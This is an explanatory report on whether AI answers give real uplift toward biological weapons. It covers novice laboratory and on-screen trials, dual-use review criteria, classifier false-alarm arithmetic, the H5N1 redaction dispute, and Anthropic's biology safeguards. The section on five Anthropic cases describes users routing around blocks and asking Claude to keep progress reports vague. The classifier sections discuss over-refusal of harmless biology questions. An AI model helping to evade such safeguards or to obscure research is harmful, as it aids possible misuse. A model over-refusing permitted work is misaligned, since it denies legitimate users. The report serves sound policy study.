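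Developers still run exercises of this kind before release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that was too small for statistical significance. It also involved no laboratory work, so it could not show whether participants could carry out the plans they wrote.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uplift in knowledge, which may produce a better plan, from uplift in skill, which shows in the work a person completes. The researchers ran a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico with ten employee volunteers who had never done laboratory work. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the other five had only the internet. Each had about three days and up to two attempts to make harmless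 laboratory bacteria produce a particular protein.

Three of the five AI users completed the work on their first attempt, compared with one of the other five volunteers. After two attempts, four AI users and three of the others had completed it. A final chemical test confirmed the protein for three AI users and two of the others. The AI users did better on all three counts, but if AI made no difference, groups this small would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in their favour about one time in four. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the second-attempt figures are weak evidence of what either group could have done alone.

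The researchers learned more from watching the volunteers. In an earlier version of the experiment, a form of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but volunteers said its long replies slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should examine how AI helps or hinders people, because they will rarely be large enough to measure how much it does.

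Active Site, a US research nonprofit, tried to measure this in a trial that ran from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied some kind of biology. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had the internet alone. Both groups could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

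The participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out how to complete five tasks with low-risk materials. Three of the tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and finishing all three was the main measure of success. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial is a close test of answer-only AI because the models affected the work only through what participants read. The models also ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous questions, so the results reflect what the models could do rather than what their developers normally allow.

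Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) finished all three tasks. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when success is this rare, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more AI users had finished, their success rate would have been 7.8 percent and AI would have appeared to help.

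The other measures favoured AI slightly. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI users would succeed at a typical task 1.4 times as often as the others, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest harm, no effect and a substantial benefit, but makes a very large benefit unlikely. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and AI users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On one task, AI users succeeded about six days sooner.

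These partial gains could mean that AI users would have finished more often with more time, or that AI helps people past the early obstacles but not the later ones. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, and the difference matters because a determined person would not have to stop after eight weeks.

Real projects would be harder in some ways. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. In other ways, the trial may have made AI look less useful than it is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, published the reflections of one of the trial's senior authors, who notes that the trial measured the models and their users together. Participants who were slow to learn to use AI would have got less from it than it could offer. Four new leading models came out during the trial,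 and the newest model participants could use dated from August 2025.

### Novices at a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. All the tasks were done on a computer ("in silico"), with no laboratory work. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered difficult written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them completed a single longer task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

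Participants answered about 5 percent of the questions correctly with only the internet and just over 17 percent with AI, about three and a half times as many. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is a ratio of odds. AI users did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also outscored human experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

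The eighth set of tasks helps test the claim that everything is already public. The researchers gave both groups the key published paper for those tasks, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because finding the right source was the hardest part of the work, and both groups could now skip it. If so, much of the benefit of AI elsewhere may have come from finding and sorting public information, which is help that people who make the "already public" argument treat as worthless. This evidence is only suggestive, because mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that set.

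Zhang and colleagues also looked at how AI helped. Participants said they most valued explanations and help finding information. With AI, however, the share of written responses in which a major error was corrected rose by 37 percentage points, while the amount of independent research and explanation hardly changed. The researchers think error correction may account for more of the improvement than explanation does. This supports the view that an answering system can do things for a reader that a paper cannot, at least when the mistake is visible on a screen.

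The study's participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort, and the researchers could not completely rule out secret chatbot use in the comparison group. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole gap, and secret use would have narrowed it.

### Why the laboratory and the screen disagree

Both studies used models from mid-2025, so newer models cannot explain the difference between their results. Part of the difference comes from how the studies measured success. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, whereas Hong and colleagues' main measure required success at three demanding tasks in a row. A person can improve at many separate steps and still fail the whole sequence, which is roughly what happened in the laboratory.

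On-screen tests are also easier for an AI system because experts write the questions. The expert has already identified the problem, chosen the relevant facts and put them into technical language. A beginner in a laboratory has to do all of this before asking anything, and may also fail to recognise a bad answer. On one laboratory task, where the models often gave incorrect recommendations, AI users requested their first materials sooner than the others did but were no more likely to request the right ones.

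Overconfidence makes this worse. When AI users in the screen study said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. A confident mistake that would lose one mark on a test can waste days in a laboratory, and the person may not learn which of the previous week's decisions caused the failure.

Text is also a poor way to teach some physical skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. AI users rated AI as less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Two-fifths of the AI users never uploaded a photograph of their work, so they missed one way a model can find mistakes. But people who used the models more, or sent more pictures, did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. This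 is some evidence that asking more follow-up questions doesn't lead directly to more success, which conflicts with what the UK AI Security Institute saw in its own studies.

These results mostly support the tacit-knowledge argument. Very few novices succeeded, even with a free laboratory, the correct materials and good models to consult. But more people than expected completed, without AI, one task that the researchers had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Lack of skill stops most people, but even specialists cannot reliably predict at which tasks it will do so.

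### From trial results to risk

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tested those predictions by asking 77 people to forecast the trial's results before they came out. The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were the least accurate, expecting 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, perhaps because people who have had a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn.

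The forecasters also estimated the chance that human action, accidental or deliberate, would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent after they learned the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI users succeeded five times as often as others, they put the risk at 0.7 percent.

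These forecasts are opinions, and the forecasters had just been wrong about the trial itself. But the forecasts give a rough idea of how informed people connect a laboratory result to the formula for expected added harm. The forecasters think a large gain in skill would matter, but that other obstacles would offset much of its effect.

According to Inside Privacy's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, found that AI systems can write laboratory instructions, help fix failed experiments and answer technical questions, but that how much this adds to real-world risk remains very uncertain because of the practical barriers to making a weapon. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that several companies released models with stronger safeguards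 in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This precaution is reasonable when the possible damage is very large and the available trials are small.

Newer reviews have not settled how much of the barrier is knowledge, as opposed to skill and equipment. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, still lists the question as unanswered. The two laboratory experiments tested models that were more than a year old by then, so they are poor evidence about newer ones.

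The claim that information is already public has therefore held up less well than the claim about skill. Novices with internet access did worse than AI users on screen-based tasks, even though both groups could look up the same published facts. In the laboratory, AI could make little visible difference because the novices lacked skill. Developers who want to argue that answers add little should base the argument on skill, and should repeat the laboratory trials as models improve. METR suggests doing so about twice a year. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but later ones should be quicker to set up.

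The argument from skill also explains how the Scientist AI's answers could greatly help honest researchers and do little for dishonest ones. Honest researchers usually have laboratories, training and colleagues, so they can use a good answer at once, while a hostile novice has none of these. But the same reasoning implies that a hostile expert would benefit as much as an honest one. Chan and colleagues note that experts in neighbouring fields may also use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

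In the formula, a few such people can outweigh many novices. If AI raised the chance of success from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 for each of two skilled people, it would add 0.02 expected events, as much as for the hundred novices in the earlier example. Neither laboratory experiment included anyone with that kind of skill, so there is hardly any laboratory evidence that answers add little for skilled readers. METR notes that trials with experts would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

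## Recognising a dangerous finding or question

The third premise is that someone can recognise answers that could help a skilled and hostile reader. Biologists, editors and officials have been writing tests for dangerous findings since the early 2000s, and AI companies now need similar tests for questions and answers.

### Tests for a dangerous finding

A committee of the US National Academies wrote the first influential list in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, gives the seven categories of experiment that the committee wanted safety panels to review before work began: those that would defeat a vaccine, create resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs, make a microbe more harmful, make it spread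 more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

A reviewer can apply this list quickly because they need to consider only what an experiment would do. But vaccine designers also need to know how microbes escape vaccines, so an experiment can match the list and still be mostly useful. US government policies of 2012 and 2014 used a similar method, covering seven kinds of experiment on 15 named microbes and toxins. Experts quoted in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) thought these policies were too broad, because some of the listed work posed little danger, and also too narrow, because new techniques could be dangerous without involving anything listed.

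NSABB had added a more general criterion in 2007, its definition of DURC. *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (NSABB, 2012) repeats that definition, which covers research that can reasonably be expected, on current understanding, to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply to threaten public health, farming or the environment. The word "directly" narrows the class a great deal, since almost any discovery might contribute to a weapon after enough further work. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) quotes a later US definition that drops the word and instead covers research that someone could misapply with little or no modification.

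Both versions leave the reviewer to decide how much further work is too much. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), who had both served on NSABB, concluded that the idea of dual use had failed to make clear which research needed extra scrutiny.

The DURC criterion identifies research that needs thought, but most of that research can still go ahead and appear in print. To help with the decision about publication, NSABB wrote a set of questions, which it first issued in 2007 and reprinted as *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*. In the version it used in 2012, reviewers first ask about risk:

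- Does the paper contain new information that someone could deliberately misuse?
- Does it expose a weakness in public health defences?
- Could someone use it against crops, animals or the environment?
- How soon could the harm occur?
- Might the public misunderstand the finding, or the press sensationalise it?

They then ask how the finding would help public health, farming and science, and how soon. Before weighing these benefits against the risks, they check for a rare exception. NSABB advises against communicating a finding, whatever its benefits, if people with little skill and ordinary materials could soon use it to do severe harm to a large population and no adequate defence exists.

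In 2012, after a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) set out four attributes of H5N1 research that might call for something other than ordinary publication. The first is that the research produces a strain that spreads more easily or causes worse disease, with a risk of substantial harm. The second is that the harm could come in the near term. The third is that countermeasures such as vaccines are missing, weak or in short supply. The fourth is that someone could misuse the work with little further information and only skills, technology and materials that are easy to obtain. The board thought the same attributes could apply to research on other infectious agents.

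These attributes are more useful than the Fink list because they concern consequences, but they are also harder to apply. NSABB did not require a study to have all four, and it allowed that one could be decisive if serious enough. It also acknowledged that phrases such as "substantial harm" and "near-term" require judgement. Its members had used the earlier questions on the H5N1 papers and still split 12 to 6 over one of the papers.

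### The 1918 influenza virus

In September 2005 the US government faced a harder case than most, involving papers by two groups of scientists on the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. One paper covered the virus's genes, and the other covered a live reconstruction of it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both manuscripts and concluded that the scientists should communicate the research openly. According to Rappert, the journals also judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and both papers appeared that year.

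Only one of the four tests, the Fink list, existed at the time. It fits the case awkwardly because it describes changes to a microbe, whereas these scientists had restored an old one. The DURC criterion fits much better because the reconstructed virus was dangerous without any further discovery.

The four attributes give a mixed result. The severity is obvious from history, and the risk was near-term because the virus already existed again. Whether countermeasures were adequate is debatable, since doctors in 2005 had flu vaccines and antiviral drugs that nobody had in 1918, but not enough of them for a pandemic. Ease of misuse is the weakest attribute, because the work had taken specialist laboratories years. A reviewer who required all four attributes would probably have supported publication, while one who decided on severity alone might have objected.

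The benefits were also considerable. Knowing why this strain was so lethal could help scientists recognise a similar one in nature, and health officials could use the finding only if the authors shared it. The decision was therefore defensible, but it came from weighing the tests' answers against one another, and the tests include no method for this. Rappert makes the same complaint about NSABB's 2007 framework, which set out a procedure for reviewing research but did not specify how to measure future harms and benefits.

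### What the journals found

Editors had already promised to carry out such reviews. The American Society for Microbiology, whose journals handled much of the relevant research, had urged the National Academy of Sciences to bring together publishers, scientists and security experts. The academy held a one-day workshop in Washington on 9 January 2003. A group of editors, scientists and officials met separately the next day and produced the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Rappert counts 32 editors, most of them American, who agreed to modify or reject a paper if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits".

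Journal editors rarely flagged manuscripts as potentially dangerous. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the society's journals after they adopted the guidance, editors sent three for extra security review, or about one in 5,300. The Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology manuscripts between 2005 and 2008. Its editors identified 28 as having dual-use potential, about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies about six more papers from 2015 and 2016 that needed a technical assessment, none of which the journal rejected because of risk.

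The society's journals have the most thorough procedure on record. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini et al., 2023) describes how software searches each manuscript for worrying terms, including the names of regulated microbes and toxins, while staff separately work through a set of questions. The editor-in-chief reviews any manuscript that either check flags and can consult a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. The case study reports that the journals have never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, although they have published some with an accompanying editorial.

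Most journals had nothing comparable. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals by Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7 percent had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8 percent had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

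The lack of rejections needs a different explanation from the shortage of flags. An editor who flags a paper and then publishes it has recognised a possible danger and decided to accept it. That was often reasonable, since NSABB itself thought that scientists could responsibly publish most DURC. Editors also had few alternatives. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* notes that US policy since 1985 had recognised only open publication and official secrecy, so editors almost always published in full. The best-known disputes ended the same way. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists work on the 1918 virus, two kinds of bird flu and the horsepox synthesis, all of which was published.

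The shortage of flags is more relevant to the third premise. It may mean that very little published biology is dangerous. Most papers have no connection with weapons, and a single paper usually adds only a little to what others have reported. Rappert also cites the head of the US institute that funded much of the country's biodefence research, who reportedly said that in recent decades its parent agency had never looked back at a study it had funded and decided that funding or publishing it was a mistake.

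But the screen may also have been weak. Michael Imperiale told the National Academies that neither editors nor reviewers were properly trained to identify dual-use research of concern (DURC), and that it was unfair to ask journals to do it. Rappert adds that reviewers usually take the benefits of research for granted and expect someone to prove the risks, which is difficult when there have been so few biological attacks to learn from.

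He also cites a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Nearly one in six said they had changed what they studied, whom they worked with or what they published because they were worried about bioterrorism. Only 16 percent of those contacted completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the survey suggests that researchers notice dangers that formal reviews don't record. That could be because the reviews are poor or because scientists deal with the worst problems before an editor sees them.

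The journals' counts include only the papers that someone flagged, so they don't show how many the screening missed. A count of 28 could mean that the screen caught every paper worth flagging, or that there were 280 and it missed nine out of ten. To find out which, independent experts would have to agree on what to look for and review a sample of the papers that passed.

### How far experts agree

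Greene, Alexanian and Palmer tested whether they would by asking 18 experts who had reviewed such research, and 49 synthetic biology students, to assess up to four real student projects each, using questions adapted from US government guidance. Between eight and 11 of the experts assessed each project.

On two of the four projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. Two experts chosen at random agreed on only about 60 percent of the possible precautions for a project. The experts' estimates of how much current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern (DURC) ranged from 3 to 100 percent. Their risk ratings varied as much as the students' did. The students rated each project before and after working through the government's questions, and on average the questions made no measurable difference.

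The disagreement affects what a panel would decide. For one project, two of eight experts wanted to stop the work. US policy allows panels as small as five. If that proportion is typical, a randomly chosen panel of five would have about a 24 percent chance, (1 − 2/8)⁵, of including nobody who wanted to stop the project. For another project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is about 51 percent. Two universities could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same research because they had appointed different people.

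Greene and colleagues list several reasons why their results may exaggerate the problem. Their experts worked alone, whereas real panels discuss a project and can question the researchers. The study also used borderline projects, none of which involved highly dangerous microbes. Experts would presumably agree more about obvious cases, such as a routine paper on plant growth, but those hardly need a test, and AI developers will have the same difficulty with borderline cases. If experienced reviewers label the same example differently, a classifier trained on their labels has no single correct answer to learn.

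### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if dangerous questions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people ask 10 million questions and 10 of them are dangerous. The classifier catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones:

dangerous questions flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

harmless questions flagged = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

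The classifier therefore catches nine or ten dangerous questions and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless question in a million, a thousand times fewer than it does now.

An editor can read 28 flagged manuscripts over several years, but at 100 million questions a day this classifier would produce about 100,000 flags daily. Biologists couldn't read that many, so most flagged questions would have to be handled on the automatic label alone. A slower second check could help. If it cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 95 percent of the true ones, about 100 false alarms would remain for every nine dangerous questions. It would perform this well only if its mistakes differed from those of the first check, and both are likely to flag harmless questions that resemble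 dangerous ones.

An overall error rate also doesn't show which users the errors affect. If 100,000 of the 10 million questions are about biology and all the false alarms are in that group, the classifier blocks one biology question in ten. Programmers and accountants would never notice, but a medical student might be blocked every day. Blocking a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one is called over-refusal.

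Even 10,000 false alarms may still be worth accepting. In the earlier example, answering 100 ill-intentioned people added 2,000 expected deaths, or 20 per person. If the ten dangerous questions come from ten such people, stopping 9.5 of them prevents 190 expected deaths. About one in 53 of the 10,000 wrongful refusals would have to cause a death to do as much damage. Few refused questions are that important, although a doctor's question about a poisoned patient might be. The calculation assumes that a refused person cannot get the answer elsewhere.

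Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this choice. The company released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model, with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests showed that the model could give malicious users significant help they could not find elsewhere. By Anthropic's own estimate, the second premise was false for this model. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

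The system passed blocked questions to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users could still get an answer. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but users still complained. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the classifier and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced an update to its classifier that, in the company's own tests, cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85 percent. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use questions.

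For every 1,000 questions the old classifier would have blocked, the new one would block about 150, a drop of 85 percent. If the new classifier still catches the dangerous questions, most of the earlier blocks must have been false alarms. But we can't tell from the 85 percent figure how many of those 150 questions are harmless, or how many dangerous ones now get through. Anthropic says it deliberately keeps a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some questions that are very likely harmless.

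Most of the improvement came from questions that are fairly easy to recognise, such as those about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Work in those fields is often dual-use. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the microbe it protects against, and a common blood-pressure drug came from research on snake venom.

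### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat intelligence report on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the details of the research and the names of the people, institutions and countries. It stressed that these were working scientists and did not claim that any of them meant harm.

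The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and has no licensed treatment. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. The request had come through a service for life scientists in regions where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed other AI companies and governments, but the operator returned within days. The service sent refused questions to another company's model, and Claude later helped edit written material from the same research.

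In the second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help health officials spot a dangerous natural strain early, but could also help someone create one. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so all the exchanges were with its weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis, study design and writing.

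The third case was another grant application, for research on orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox and mpox viruses. The applicant, at a state-linked infectious disease laboratory, wanted to understand how these viruses suppress the body's defences. That knowledge could help someone weaken or strengthen such a virus. The applicant used Opus 5 to draft the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, and the classifier did not block it.

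The last two cases mainly concerned toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher compiled a catalogue of venom components from several groups of animals and built software to design new molecules from it. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the material related to paralysis. The other researcher used computers to redesign a range of toxins for a national research programme, again largely for medical purposes, and asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Both projects had state support. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so it let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic closed both accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude.

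The classifiers therefore worked best where Anthropic had decided in advance that a subject was off limits. In the other three cases, the subject was open to legitimate researchers, and the decision depended on the person's intent. Anthropic concluded that where it cannot reliably identify intent, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

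Intent can be hidden even from the people doing the research. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If an AI system had asked them what their research was for, they could have honestly given a misleading answer.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thought the cases were weaker evidence than they might appear. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes him as saying that all the research concerned microbes that circulate naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health now, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". A military connection does not show that research is for weapons either, since the US military also studies diseases that might affect its troops.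 Koblentz accepted that hiding one's identity from an AI company could be a sign of a secret programme, but it could also mean that a scientist in a blocked country wanted the best available tools. To decide, he would examine the researcher's publications, institution and funding, and any other evidence that the country had a weapons programme.

His point about natural diseases fits the first three cases better than the two about toxins. It undermines any attempt to infer intent from the subject, the employer or the use of a disguised account, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to close the accounts, because the users had broken its regional rules whatever their motives. Anthropic had thousands of messages in one case and draft grant applications in two others, far more than a classifier gets from a single question, and its investigators still couldn't tell whether the work was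 hostile.

Anthropic's wider 30-day search found a similar mixture among about 35 research efforts connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Blocking them all would mostly have stopped harmless research, just as the hypothetical classifier mostly flags harmless questions.

### A Scientist AI as the filter

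The second copy of the Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed as a guardrail, could also recognise dangerous answers. It would estimate the probability that giving an answer would lead to harm, rather than label the answer "safe" or "dangerous". The system would withhold the answer if the estimate was above a limit that people had chosen.

Using the Scientist AI as a filter has advantages over using an ordinary classifier. Because the Scientist AI is meant to average over competing theories, it should report uncertainty where the evidence is divided, whereas a classifier trained on reviewers' labels might confidently repeat the more common view. The filter could also estimate NSABB's four attributes separately and explain each estimate, to show a human reviewer where the uncertainty is.

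A better estimate is still limited by the evidence. In the invented example, fewer than one flagged question in 1,000 was dangerous. If the filter had no more information about those questions than the classifier did, its best estimate for each would be about 0.1 percent. It would then answer them all, including the nine or ten dangerous ones, if its limit were 1 percent, and refuse them all if its limit were 0.01 percent. To do better, it would have to tell the dangerous questions from the harmless ones, and in Anthropic's cases the difference was often the user's intent. Questions that look harmless one at a time can also add up to something dangerous, so the filter would need to consider more than the latest question.

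The filter's estimates would also be hard to check, because there have been too few biological attacks to test them against. Researchers could compare the estimates with expert opinion, but Greene and colleagues found that experts disagree widely. Researchers could instead test how well the filter predicts laboratory success, but as in the uplift trials, that would be only indirect evidence about attacks.

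Part of the experts' disagreement may be about what counts as harm rather than about facts. One project in Greene and colleagues' study involved making an illegal drug with possible medical uses, and students rated it much riskier than experts did. Greene and colleagues suspect that the two groups disagreed about whether illegal drugs belonged in a security review. More accurate prediction would not resolve this, because someone still has to decide what the filter should treat as harm and how much harm justifies refusing an honest researcher.

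The filter might be most useful for answers that nobody has published. A classifier trained on known dangers may not recognise a new one, whereas a system that reasons about causes might work out where a finding could lead. To do so, it would need to understand the danger at least as well as the system it was checking, and its developers would have to protect it as carefully as that system. They would also have to keep its estimates private, because a ranking of answers by danger would be an attention hazard.

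## Redaction and delay

Recognising a dangerous answer is useful only if developers can do something better than refuse to give it. The fourth premise is that they can trim, delay or restrict such answers without losing their value. NSABB described similar alternatives to ordinary publication, in which a scientist or journal changes the content, timing or distribution of a communication. Redaction changes the content by removing some details from a finding before release, and delay changes the timing. Biologists have tried both, most publicly in the dispute over two papers on bird flu.

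### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Health officials feared that it might evolve to spread easily from person to person. In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel that called for experiments on how this could happen. The NIH then funded several projects, including one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both teams produced modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of people. By autumn 2011 Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*, and the journals were preparing to publish them.

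Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes how the US government then asked NSABB for advice. On 12 October couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight board members, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction before.

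Paul Keim, a microbiologist who was the board's acting chair, later explained the vote to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012). The members agreed unanimously that the papers should not appear in full, but they split over whether to redact them instead. Arturo Casadevall, another microbiologist on the board, at first disliked the idea of removing information because he thought it could lead to more censorship. He changed his mind when the evidence persuaded him that others could repeat the work too easily. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, stressed that nobody could take the details back after publication.

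The US health department accepted the advice and passed it on in December. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, so the journals were free to refuse. They agreed on the condition that responsible scientists who needed the missing details for their work could get them. *Science* wanted a "written, transparent plan" for this, according to *One Study, Two Paths*, and Physics Today's *Dilemma of freedom vs security confronts science in a new way* reports a similar view from the editor of *Nature*. The board's chair also said that it never meant to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them, as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts.

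In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers paused this kind of experiment for 60 days to allow time for discussion. The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They included the researchers, people who had overseen or might publish the work, and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers.

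The meeting's report, in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), lists practical questions that the redaction plan left open. Somebody would have to decide who qualified for the details, send them securely to laboratories around the world, and make sure the recipients kept them confidential. No organisation had a way to do this. Some participants also doubted that redaction would protect much, because knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. The group concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers and preferred full publication, but only after a public explanation of the research and a review of its safety.

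Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their manuscripts, and NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Members spent two hours reading the new versions, questioned both authors and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's, subject to some scientific clarifications. Even while recommending publication, they asked Fouchier to leave out some further information that he had told them about at the meeting.

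In April, NIH director Francis Collins announced in his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) that the government agreed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's later that year, after the Dutch government required an export licence for it.

### Why the board changed its mind

Most accounts conflate three reasons for the reversal, which have different implications for the fourth premise. If new facts showed that the papers were less dangerous than the board had thought, redaction had become unnecessary. If the details turned out to be more valuable, redaction would have sacrificed too much. If nobody could deliver the details to the right people, redaction might still work wherever there is a way to do so.

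The new facts came mainly from the authors. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reported that Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Not everyone had understood this from the first version. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that neither paper would allow anyone to misuse the research in the near term. Keim testified that the security briefing gave many members the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse.

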